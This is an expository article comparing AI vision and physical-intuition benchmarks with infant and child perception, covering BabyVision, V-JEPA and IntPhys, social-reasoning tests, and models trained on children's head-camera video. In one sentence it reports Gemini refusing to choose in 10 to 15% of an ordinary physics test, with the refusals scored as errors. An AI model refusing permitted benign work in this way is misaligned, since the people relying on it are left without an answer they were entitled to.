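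The KidVis paper also reports that larger models were not reliably better, and concludes that basic perception needs new designs rather than bigger models. Qwen3-VL scored 34 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 39 with 8 billion and 36 with 30 billion. This is thin evidence for the conclusion. With four options per question, guessing would earn 25 points, and most of the open models tested scored below 40, so there was little ability to compare. On BabyVision, the same family did improve with size, if unevenly, from 14.6% at 4 billion parameters to 22.2% at 235 billion. OpenAI's models also improved on KidVis, from 40 with GPT-4o to 67 with GPT-5. Their sizes are not public, so the gain could have come from design, training or scale.

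### How BabyVision scores rose during 2026

Most of the later BabyVision scores come from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Its *Kimi K2.6*, which describes its model from earlier in the year, gives each score with and without Python, a programming language. *Kimi K3* (2026), which announced the next model in July, gives only scores with Python. All the scores are percentages, and adults scored 94.1% on the original test.

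| Model | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 38.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not given | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 83.6 |
| Kimi K3 | not given | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 88.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | not given | 90.5 |

Without tools, the best score had risen only from 49.7% to 51.6% since January. With Python, GPT-5.4 had already scored 80.2%. Comparing January's 49.7% with July's 90.5% therefore mixes two different tests. League tables do not always show which test a score comes from. LLM Stats, a website that collects published results, lists Kimi K2.6's BabyVision score as 68.5%, although the model reached only 39.8% without Python.

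Moonshot has a stake in the results, since it competes with the other companies in the table and several of its employees helped create BabyVision. For the older group of models, it took its rivals' scores without tools from public reports but ran the Python tests itself. It had little obvious reason to flatter its competitors, and four of their models beat Kimi K3 or came within five points of it. But another laboratory could get different results with other instructions or a different step limit, so the order of models a few points apart is uncertain.

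### What running code on a picture does

A model that can use Python looks at the picture and writes a short program. A computer runs the program and returns the output, which may be a number, a list or a new picture. The model can then write another program. Moonshot allowed Kimi K2.6 up to 50 such steps per question.

The simplest use is to cut out part of the picture and enlarge it. All the encoder's patches then cover one crossing instead of the whole tangle, which can restore detail that resizing removed. *ResVision* achieved its gains on fine visual differences in a related way.

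Code can also take over the visual task itself. A maze is a good example:

1. The program reads the picture as a grid of brightness values and marks each pixel as wall or passage.
2. It starts at the entrance and labels every neighbouring passage pixel "1", then every unlabelled neighbour of those "2", and so on.
3. When the labels reach the exit, it goes back from each number to the next lower one until it arrives at the entrance.

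The pixels the program visits on the way back form a shortest route. The model has to recognise that the picture is a maze and find the two openings, but it doesn't have to trace a path visually. The program also avoids the 10% risk of error at each junction that the model faced in the earlier example. If it has separated walls from passages correctly, it will find the exit.

Other puzzles can be just as easy for a program. To find the odd one out in a grid of 100 figures, it can cut the grid into 100 squares, subtract them from one another pixel by pixel and report the square that differs most. It can also separate lines of different colours by their colour. Lines of the same colour are harder because they merge where they cross, so the program needs another rule, such as continuing straight on. Counting the hidden blocks in a stack is harder still, because no simple calculation on the pixels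 gives the number. The model must first interpret the picture as a solid object.

A child who runs a finger along a line makes the task easier in much the same way, and nobody would conclude that she can't see. A score with Python is thus a fair measure of whether a system can solve the puzzle, but a poor measure of how well it sees, especially when there is no time for dozens of steps or the edges are less clean than in a printed maze.

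### Better sight, better tools or more practice

Scores may have risen because models perceive more, work around weak perception, or have trained on similar puzzles. The figures give some indication of how much each contributed.

Perception probably improved a little. OpenAI's score without tools rose from 34.4% with GPT-5.2 to 49.7% with GPT-5.4, but over the same period Google's models gained about two points and Anthropic's less than one, and Kimi K2.6 scored only 3.3 points higher than K2.5. Even gains without tools need not come from sharper vision, since a model can also get better at reasoning about its encoder's output. Kimi's encoder stayed about the same size, with about 400 million parameters in K2.6 and 401 million in K3, according to the two model descriptions, while the whole model grew from 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion. The newer encoder may still be better trained.

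The evidence that models can work around weak perception is much stronger, at least up to GPT-5.4. Python added 30.5 points to that model's score and 28.7 to Kimi K2.6's. It added only 4 points to Kimi K2.5's, so access to Python was not enough by itself. Without Python, K2.6 scored almost the same as K2.5, so it must have been much better at deciding what to compute and using the result.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card suggests that code helps much more with questions that require close inspection of a picture than with those that require expert knowledge. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the university-level test, using Python raised K3's score only from 81.6% to 83.4%. On ZeroBench, a set of extremely difficult visual puzzles, it raised the share solved in at least one of five attempts from 23% to 41%.

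Two other tests give some reason to doubt that the models' unaided vision has kept pace. PerceptionBench is Moonshot's own test of basic visual abilities, and Moonshot doesn't mention Python in reporting the results. The five models that scored between 81% and 91% on BabyVision with Python scored between 47% and 60% on PerceptionBench. Moonshot gives no human score, so these results don't show how far the models are from human sight. *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3*, published by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, compares the two models on five practical tasks. Gemini averaged 76.8% and K3 56%, although K3 is 17 points ahead on BabyVision with Python. This reversal is weak evidence about perception, because the tasks are different and the models took only about ten seconds per picture, which leaves little time for long reasoning. But it does suggest that a high score on BabyVision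 with Python doesn't carry over to visual work in general.

Practice on similar puzzles is the hardest explanation to assess. The questions have been public since January, so copies may be in the training data, and any company can generate unlimited mazes and odd-one-out puzzles. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, training on 1,400 practice puzzles raised the score by only 4.8 points and made line tracing worse. But the model was small and had no tools, and its training puzzles were easier than the test. Large companies can give their models far more practice, including practice in writing programs for such puzzles.

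Kimi K2.6 can't have memorised many of the answers, because a model that had would give them with or without Python, and its score without Python stayed below 40%. It may still have learned which program solves which type of puzzle, a useful skill that would fail on an unfamiliar type. K3 and the models listed with it can't be checked for memorisation in the same way, because Moonshot gives no scores without tools. Their further gains, from about 80% to 90%, could have come from any of the three sources.

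New puzzles of unfamiliar types could help separate these explanations. If models solved them without code, better perception would be the likely explanation. If models solved them only with code, they would have a general way to work around weak perception. If they failed with and without code, the gains on BabyVision would seem to come from practice on familiar types of puzzle. A larger group of children, from more than one school, should take the same new puzzles, because the youngest group's results on the original 20 questions are too uncertain to serve as a target.

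## Expecting what objects and people will do next

The puzzles in BabyVision and KidVis are static. At home, balls roll behind sofas, cups slide off tables and people reach for things, so seeing well also means expecting what comes next. Infants form some of these expectations within months of birth. Video models have learned some too, but a moving object can disappear from their predictions less than a second after it goes out of sight.

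### Hidden and colliding objects

Object permanence is the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight. According to *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), the psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants acquire it gradually and through their own actions. He had noticed that babies under about eight months don't lift a cloth to get a toy they have just watched disappear beneath it. But lifting the cloth and then taking the toy also requires planning, which these babies may lack.

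In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published a test that required infants only to look. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though the full swing was the movement they had already tired of. When the box stood beside the screen, out of its path, infants did not look longer at the full swing. Baillargeon later found the same reaction at four and a half months, and in some infants at three and a half.

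Spelke and colleagues dropped a ball behind a screen and then lifted the screen. Four-month-olds looked longer if the ball was lying under a shelf it would have had to pass through. But they did not look longer at a ball that had apparently stopped in mid-air, so they seemed to expect objects to be solid before they expected them to fall. In Baillargeon's collision experiments, infants of two and a half months expected a toy to move when a rolling cylinder hit it, and by about six months they expected a bigger cylinder to knock it further. Expectations about appearance develop more slowly. Teresa Wilcox found that infants noticed at four and a half months when an object came out from behind a narrow screen with a different shape, but did not notice a change of colour until eleven and a half months.

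Psychologists still disagree about how to interpret infants' longer looks. Critics of the drawbridge experiment pointed out that infants who are not yet fully bored often prefer a familiar sight, and the full swing was the familiar one. It also contains more movement than the shorter swing. The control with the box to one side counts against both explanations. So does the variety of set-ups that have produced similar results, since a preference for the familiar would have to favour the impossible event in each of them.

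Children are late to act on what they seem to know as infants, which is a harder problem for the view that infants understand these events. In experiments around 2000, a ball rolled behind a screen with several doors, and a wall that stuck up above the screen showed where the ball must have stopped. Most two-year-olds opened the wrong door. An infant's longer look therefore probably shows that she noticed a mismatch with what she expected, but not that she could use the expectation to find anything.

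Total looking time can also miss a reaction. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites one infant study in which looks at particular regions revealed a sensitivity that total looking time did not, and another in which changes in pupil size over time showed reactions that an average would have hidden. Researchers face the same difficulty when they give the test to machines.

### Measuring surprise in a video model

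V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, learns from ordinary videos by self-supervised learning. Software hides large blocks of each video, and the vision encoder turns the visible part into lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the lists that the hidden part would have produced, and its prediction can turn out to be wrong. The predictor doesn't have to guess every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact flicker of leaves.

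After training, researchers show the model the first few frames of a clip and have it predict the lists for the next few. They then encode the frames that actually follow and measure the distance between the two:

$$S_t = \lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat{z}_t$ is the prediction made from the frames at time $t$, $z_t$ is the encoding of what followed, and the bars mean that the differences between matching numbers are added up, ignoring their signs. Researchers call $S_t$ surprise, though it is only a prediction error. They repeat the measurement along the clip, take the average $\bar{S}$, and compare a possible clip with an impossible one that is otherwise the same:

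$$D = \bar{S}_{\text{impossible}} - \bar{S}_{\text{possible}}$$

If $D$ is positive, the model gets the pair right. Guessing would give 50%.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and the model's list has only three numbers, with the first high when a ball is visible. When the ball is due to come out, the model predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.5). In the possible clip, the ball appears and the encoder gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.5), so the surprise is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. In the impossible clip, nothing comes out and the encoder gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.5), so the surprise is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8. If the three earlier measurements were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 in both clips, the averages are 0.25 and 0.40, and $D$ is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

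Real differences are far smaller. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports an average difference of 0.0078 for object permanence, with surprise in the possible clips at about 0.56. The model's prediction error was only about 1.4% higher in the impossible clips. The two clips in a pair are almost identical, so the error from the one impossible event is small compared with the ordinary prediction error in the rest of the clip.

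### V-JEPA's scores

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three collections of clips. It picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also computer-generated but covers more kinds of event, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses films of real objects. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than networks with random settings. The same was true of two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to say in words which of two clips was impossible. Gemini refused to choose in 10 to 15% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors.

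On a separate set of IntPhys clips, V-JEPA equalled or beat adults recruited online for every property tested. Both the model and the adults did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen. V-JEPA's scores are best-case in one respect, because the researchers chose the number of frames it saw to maximise its accuracy for each property, whereas infants aren't told which property is being tested. With a fixed number of frames, its scores fell but stayed above chance.

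A smaller V-JEPA, trained five times on instructional videos, gives an idea of which expectations the model had acquired. On GRASP it compared as follows with untrained networks:

| Property | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Support (things fall when nothing holds them up) | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuity (things don't jump from place to place) | 65.0% | 55.0% |
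| Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Solidity, collision, constant colour | no significant gain | |

The untrained networks beat 50% because some of the clips contain accidental clues, which is why 50% is too low a bar on GRASP.

The model's order is nearly the reverse of the infants'. Infants react to solidity and collisions by about four months, before they react to a ball that hangs in the air, whereas the model did best on support and gravity and did not reliably grasp solidity or collisions. Colour is the exception, since it comes late in infants too. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model may struggle because objects seldom collide in the training videos, because it receives too few frames per second to capture the moment of contact, or because a learner needs to handle things. The last suggestion resembles Piaget's view, but infants of two and a half months have handled almost nothing,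 so it can't be the whole explanation for them.

Garrido and colleagues also conclude that a system can learn such expectations without innate knowledge of objects. Spelke and others have argued that babies are born with, or develop very early, special systems for representing objects, known as core knowledge. V-JEPA has no such systems built in, yet one version scored over 70% on every IntPhys property after training on just 128 hours of video. This shows that general-purpose learning can produce these expectations, but not that babies acquire them this way. Unlike a baby, the model was trained on the same 128 hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video.

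### IntPhys 2 and longer gaps

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which left little room to measure further progress. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made a harder version, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each. The scenes have realistic lighting, shadows and backgrounds, and objects go out of sight for longer, sometimes because the camera turns away.

Each scene comes in four versions, which makes it hard for a model to succeed using superficial clues. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. In two versions, a brick obstacle blocks the path, and the ball either bounces off it or passes straight through, which is impossible. In the other two, the path is clear, and the ball either rolls straight on or suddenly bounces, which is impossible. Because the same movement is possible in one version and impossible in another, a model has to take the obstacle into account.

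| | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | not given |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% | not given |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |

Chance is again 50%. V-JEPA 2's held-out score corresponds to 97 of 172 pairs correct, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18. People did best on object permanence with a fixed camera, where they scored 100% and V-JEPA 2 scored 59.6%.

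The procedure mostly favoured the models. People judged one video at a time, after seeing ten examples of normal ones. The predictive models compared two matched clips, which is easier, and most of the models' scores are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. Each human score is a majority vote of three, which gave people an advantage, but that can't account for a gap of nearly 40 points.

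Bordes and colleagues think memory is a major reason for the low scores. That fits the design of V-JEPA, which takes in three or four seconds of video at a time. If an object stays hidden for longer, the model may no longer have any frame that shows it. The language models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed. In *WorldBench* (2026), a slightly more recent test of physical understanding, all five multimodal language models had the most trouble with object permanence, but their scores don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

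### What a model keeps of a hidden ball

A model could pass a violation-of-expectation test without expecting a hidden object to exist, for example because it predicts any sudden change poorly. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) therefore examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the hidden region itself.

Researchers made pairs of computer-generated scenes in which a ball moves across a textured background. In one scene the ball keeps going, and in the other it vanishes. Starting when the ball vanishes, they hid the strip along its path from the model and had the predictor fill it in. They then checked whether the prediction was closer to the encoding of the strip with the ball or without it. They did this for 60 scenes at each point in time.

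Just after the ball went out of sight, one version of V-JEPA 2 made predictions closer to "ball present" in 92% of scenes. About 0.27 seconds later, it did so in 0%. The two other sizes of the model also lost track of the ball within 0.3 seconds. Three-month-olds can keep track of a hidden moving object for about as long in the eye-movement studies mentioned earlier, although the tasks are too different to call the results a match. When the ball had stopped before it disappeared, the predictions were closer to "ball present" in 41% of scenes on average, but copying the last visible frame would have given 97 or 98%. When a box closed over the ball and carried it along, the model did not keep track of the ball at all.

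The encoder's lists showed perfectly whether a visible ball was there, but the predictor lost most of this information. It seems to fill a gap mainly from what surrounds it at the same moment, rather than from what was there before. A faint trace of the ball remained in the numbers, and when Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in V-JEPA's training, one of the three model sizes kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. These measurements come from simple drawn scenes, so it is less clear whether the same happens in films of real rooms.

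This model scores 84.2% on the original IntPhys. Xie and Alanwar gave its predictor 3,000 short steps of extra training on scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. The share of scenes in which it predicted the ball in the opened box rose from 5% to 100%, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But extra training without any boxes also raised the score, so the increase isn't good evidence that the benchmark measures object permanence. A model can score high on IntPhys with almost no expectation about a hidden object, and a rising score doesn't mean that it has acquired one.

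Xu and Cai found a related problem, which is that a model can get a pair of clips right because of its surprise at an irrelevant part of the picture. They marked where and when each impossible event becomes visible, and measured surprise only there. They tested one of their models, a V-JEPA at an early stage of training on children's head-camera video, on 150 pairs. The usual measure, averaged over the whole picture, was right for 66 pairs and the local measure for 71, both slightly below half. The two measures disagreed about 43 pairs. In 19 of those, only the usual measure was right, so the correct answer came from elsewhere in the picture. Another V-JEPA, trained by other researchers on head-camera video from three children, scored about 80% on continuity by the usual measure and 54% by the local one.

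The Stanford model that Aw and colleagues trained on video from children's head cameras did much better on a separate test. In the test, a hand moves one or two objects, and the model has to predict a later picture from an earlier one and a few patches showing where the hand has gone. Five kinds of event are used to check, for instance, whether the model can predict that an object will move as one piece, or whether pushing one object will also move another. The model scored close to 100% on almost all five kinds. V-JEPA 2 did as well after its usual training, but not when trained on the same children's videos.

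That is a strong result for so little experience, but the question is different and easier. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting picture is, so a rough guess in the right direction is enough. The model also works from two pictures less than half a second apart and has no memory beyond them, so it can't be tested for object permanence at all. Aw and colleagues acknowledge this and name longer memory as a next step.

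### Reading other people

Most of the important movement in a home comes from people, and infants begin to make sense of it early. In their first six months, they sometimes turn to look at what an adult has turned toward, at least if it is nearby. By about ten or eleven months, they follow an adult's head turn more often when the adult's eyes are open than when they are closed.

Amanda Woodward showed in 1998 that six-month-olds can infer a simple goal from a reach. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest, and then the toys were swapped. They looked longer when the hand went to the same place for the other toy than when it went to a new place for the same toy. They had apparently registered which toy the person was reaching for, rather than how the hand moved. A mechanical rod making the same movements didn't have this effect.

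At twelve months, infants also use another person's face to judge what is about to happen. In a 1985 experiment, James Sorce and colleagues placed one-year-olds at one end of a table and their mothers at the other, with an apparent drop, covered by glass, between them. Of the 19 infants whose mothers looked happy, 14 crossed, while none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid did.

Multimodal language models do poorly on inferences about people and on many about objects. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI, the start-up Elorian and the University of California, Santa Cruz collected 522 questions about photographs and short videos. Viewers must infer the answers, which the pictures don't show directly. One question asks whether a car would fit between two parked ones, and another asks why a person has stopped running after a bus. Models answer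 in their own words, and another model checks each answer against a list of required points. Twenty people scored 93.1% on the questions. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the pictures and 6.6% without them.

Models that nearly matched adults on BabyVision when using Python did much worse here without tools. Claude Fable 5 scored 34.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30% and Kimi K3 25.5%. Questions about people were the hardest kind for 21 of the 25 models. GPT-6 Astra answered 46.1% of them correctly, while humans answered 89.1% correctly.

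The human score is high partly by design. The researchers discarded about 85% of the questions their annotators wrote, including any on which reviewers disagreed about the answer. People find the remaining questions clear, so the benchmark is useful for finding things that people see and models miss. It is not a fair sample of everyday judgements, many of which people would argue about.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging a size or which way something faces, 41% to inferring what the picture leaves out, and only 5% to faulty reasoning, where the models had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. The boundary between the first two is blurry. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, which they count as a failure of inference. Counting it as perception instead would put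 perception at about 74% and inference at about 20%.

If so, thinking for longer shouldn't help much, and it didn't help reliably, raising scores overall but lowering them on some kinds of question. For questions about what had happened before the picture, GPT-6 Astra scored 48%, 64%, 50% and 56% at four increasing levels of effort. Tools helped more. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it could work through the material in many steps with Anthropic's coding software, and the best combination of model and tools reached 59.3%. Looking more closely with tools helped models notice cues they had missed and correct misidentified objects. It didn't help with errors about depth, such as taking two things for neighbours because they overlap in the picture, which numbered 102 without tools and 101 with them.

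Scores also differ widely between successive models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% on the full set and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, so a 40-point gap between models and people may not last long.

The people in this comparison were adults, and the questions are meant for "any attentive adult", so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra reads people less well than a toddler does. One of the published examples asks for the hidden label on a beaker in a numbered row, which no two-year-old could answer. A one-year-old who stops at the edge of a drop because her mother looks frightened does something simpler, but she does it quickly enough to avoid falling.

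Better vision alone may not enable models to handle social situations. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) put models into simulated encounters in which they had to achieve a goal with other people. They averaged 77.4 points where talking was mostly sufficient, and 56.5 where success depended on visible cues such as an expression, a posture or the direction of someone's gaze. The drop also appeared when the models received written descriptions of these cues, so they seem to have trouble acting on such cues even when they don't need to see them. Only 85 tasks depended on visual cues, and they may have been harder in other ways.

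The best models match people on at least one social judgement. *FriendBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can tell if two people in conversation already know each other. A crowd of human raters was right about 72% of the time with video, and the best models did equally well overall. Again, there was no comparison group of children. But the strongest models leaned towards answering "stranger" whatever the pair, and they made little use of the visible behaviour that helped people judge better than they could from sound alone.

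## Learning to see from a child's amount of experience

The vision encoders that do best on shape tests have learned from hundreds of millions of pictures or more. A toddler has mostly seen a few rooms, a few faces and the same toys every day. To find out how much this difference matters, researchers put small cameras on children's heads and train models on the recordings. These models can learn to judge depth and motion well, but they are still far worse at linking things with their names than models trained on web data.

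### Three years awake in hours, pictures and bytes

A child who is awake for about 12 hours a day accumulates

$$12 \times 365 \times 3 = 13{,}140$$

hours of experience by her third birthday. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, assume 4,000 waking hours a year, which gives 12,000.

Nobody has recorded more than a fraction of that. For SAYCam, the older of the two main collections, three children wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, *SAYCam*, 2021). *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), an early attempt to train models on the video without its sound, reports 221 hours from one child, 141 from another and 137 from the third.

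BabyView is newer and larger. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) count 863 hours from 31 children in its first 2025 release, while Aw and colleagues count 868. The whole release is 6.6% of one childhood up to the age of three, and the average child contributed only about 28 hours. The 2026 release that Frank and colleagues used has 2,701 hours from 51 children, or about 21% of one childhood up to that age.

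Current encoders learn from still pictures, so comparing them with a child requires converting her hours of visual experience into pictures. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, learned from about 1.7 billion images. If a child takes in one picture per second, she has seen 47 million by the age of three, and DINOv3 learned from 36 times as many. At a video camera's 30 frames per second, she has seen 1.4 billion, nearly as many as DINOv3, although most of them hardly differ from the one before.

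The number of pictures can't fully explain how well a model learns to see. At one picture per second, the 863 hours of BabyView contain 3.1 million pictures, more than twice as many as ImageNet. Yet self-supervised models trained on children's video have done much worse than similar models trained on ImageNet, as Aw and colleagues point out.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that a child actually takes in far more data than a language model. By his reckoning, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes per second:

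$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is more than 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text he gave for the largest language models of the time.

The figure of 10 bytes per second for each fibre is probably too high. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second, or a little over one byte per fibre. LeCun has since used one byte, which reduces the child's total to about 10¹⁴. Critics also object that one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so a learner gets less from a byte of it than from a byte of text. LeCun replies that a learner needs this regularity because it can't learn to predict something that has no pattern. People who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any visual data, so the total is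 a poor measure of what intelligence in general requires.

For vision, comparing the child with an image encoder seems fairer. DINOv3's pictures would total about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes if each had 256 by 256 pixels and three bytes per pixel. That lies between the two totals for the child, so we can't even tell from the number of bytes whether the child or DINOv3 had more to learn from.

### A model trained on one boy's recordings

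In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of SAYCam recordings from a boy aged 6 to 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of his waking hours in that period and yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

Their model learns by association. One network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance occurred together and less alike if they didn't. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the part of the training error that concerns frames is

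$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{v_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the list for a frame, $u_i$ is the list for its utterance, $v_i\cdot u_i$ measures how alike they are, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.07 in a later version of the model. Suppose a batch has only two utterances, and a frame's similarity is 0.30 to the right one and 0.23 to the wrong one. The difference, divided by 0.07, is 1, so the model gives the right utterance a probability of 73%. Further training pushes this towards 100%. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word's list gradually grows more like the lists for frames that show balls.

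To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four frames from the boy's recordings and checked whether it chose the right frame. It scored 61.6% on 22 words, where guessing would give 25%. When they shuffled the training pairs, the score fell to 26.7%, so the model had learned from which words and frames occurred together.

CLIP scored only 66.7% on this test, which makes the small model look better than it is. Words such as "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous in cluttered frames, and CLIP had trouble with them too. A classifier built on the small model's own encoder and trained on thousands of labelled frames reached 81.6%. In a second test, with 64 kinds of object photographed on a white background, the small model scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%. The small model also learned some wrong associations, such as linking "hand" with sand, because the adults mostly said "hand" when the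 boy was playing in sand.

The model had two advantages over the boy. It received written words instead of a stream of sound, and it went through the same material many times. But it saw only still frames and couldn't touch or move anything. Its success shows that a learner can pick up some nouns from very little material by association alone, which some theorists of word learning had considered too hard. Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that today's models could generalise meaningfully from less input than they get.

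More recordings from the same boy helped only slightly. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, used software to transcribe the speech in all of SAYCam. Training on about 3.5 times as much material raised the score on the 22 words from 56.9% to 63.2%. They also trained a separate model for each of the three children and tested each model on 41 words, using frames from that child's recordings. The best scores were 51%, 49% and 43%. On the white-background photographs, the models for the other two children scored 30% and 28%, barely above guessing.

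### Larger tests of models trained on children's video

In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a complete multimodal language model from scratch on SAYCam. They selected the footage using models trained on web data, a kind of help that no child gets, and kept 138 hours in which the speech seemed to fit the picture.

To test the model, they adapted ten tasks from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standardised tests for children up to 42 months old, and replaced most of its cartoons with pictures from SAYCam. It averaged 63.9%, compared with 87.6% for GPT-5, 93% for adults and 31.8% for guessing. It scored 96.4% at matching objects by which way they face, and it counted better than the older GPT-4o (47.3% against 39%). But it scored 32.4% at choosing the picture that goes with a word, compared with 95% for GPT-5 and 25% for guessing.

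The model scored high in large part because, unlike the commercial models, it had trained on about 113,000 examples of the tasks. On two tasks that Wang and colleagues left out of the training, it did little better than guessing, although both resembled tasks it had practised. It also scored only 41.1% on a version of the test made from adults' head-camera video. Children have not taken the adapted tests yet, and the researchers expect their survey of children to last a couple of years.

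Lin and colleagues set stricter rules in the EgoBabyVLM Challenge. Entrants may train only on the 863 hours of BabyView, and may not use any other images, video, text or sound, even to set an encoder's starting values. The main test, Machine-DevBench, has about 3,700 questions of ten kinds, two about single words and eight about grammar, and guessing scores 50%. The test uses words from the model's training material, from common to rare, so a model can't fail merely because a word was missing from its training.

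Lin and colleagues trained two model designs on each of four collections of roughly equal size to see what the training material contributes. One design learns to match pictures with words, as CLIP does, and the other learns to write captions. They also measured how well the words in each collection fit the pictures, on a scale where 0 means no better than random pairs and 1 is the maximum.

| Training material | Fit of words and pictures | Matching model | Captioning model |
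|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.06 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.04 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.42 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.97 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Ready-made models trained on far more web data scored between 78.8% and 93.4%.

Lin and colleagues then swapped captions between photographs. The matching model's score fell to 64.6% with half the captions wrong, 61.2% with three-quarters wrong and 48.8% with all of them wrong. A poor fit between words and pictures therefore harms learning, but it may not explain all of BabyView's low score, because the model still did clearly better with three-quarters of the captions wrong than with BabyView. Photographs also usually show their subject more clearly than a camera on a moving head does, and the captions are about twice as long as the utterances.

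Frank and colleagues separated learning to see from learning words. All their models learned words from the 2,441 hours of BabyView recorded in English, but some used a DINOv3 encoder trained on web images and others used the same type of encoder trained only on BabyView. In a four-picture test with 60 objects, the best model with a web-trained encoder scored 81.6%. The models with BabyView-trained encoders did far worse at every amount of data, though they did better than guessing once they had enough data.

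The child-trained and web-trained encoders could both sort the clean test photographs by kind almost perfectly, but the child-trained ones were much less useful for working out what a word referred to in a cluttered home. The web-trained encoders also did better when the test pictures came from the children's own videos. The main weakness of models trained only on children's video therefore seems to be in vision rather than in associating words with things.

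Frank and colleagues also compared how children and models improve with experience, using the 40 test words that appear in a standard checklist of early vocabulary. By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than any of these models but recognise few of those words. They learn very quickly in their second year, while the models improve gradually with more data. Children may need much of the first year to learn to see objects and hear words, after which they learn names easily. However, this comparison relies on parents' reports of the words their children know and on a rough conversion of training data into years of life.

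Children's video is much better training material for abilities that don't involve names than for naming. Aw and colleagues' model did about as well on most tasks when trained on 132 hours from one child as when trained on all 868 hours. It also did about as well when it went through that child's recordings only once, in order of age. It scored over 90% at judging which of two points was further away. But it can't name anything, so its success doesn't contradict the poor results on Machine-DevBench.

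### What a child's camera records

ImageNet contains over a thousand photographs of each kind of thing, mostly of different examples, whereas a child sees the same cup at every breakfast. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) examines 87 mealtimes recorded by infants' cameras at home, focusing on eight kinds of object whose names are among the first 100 nouns that American children learn. It proposes that repeated views of individual objects help infants generalise from few examples. For instance, many views of one cup could teach a child how any cup's appearance changes as it turns. The lack of variety at least does little harm, as Frank and colleagues found that training on data from one child or from a few made no meaningful difference as long as the amount of data stayed the same.

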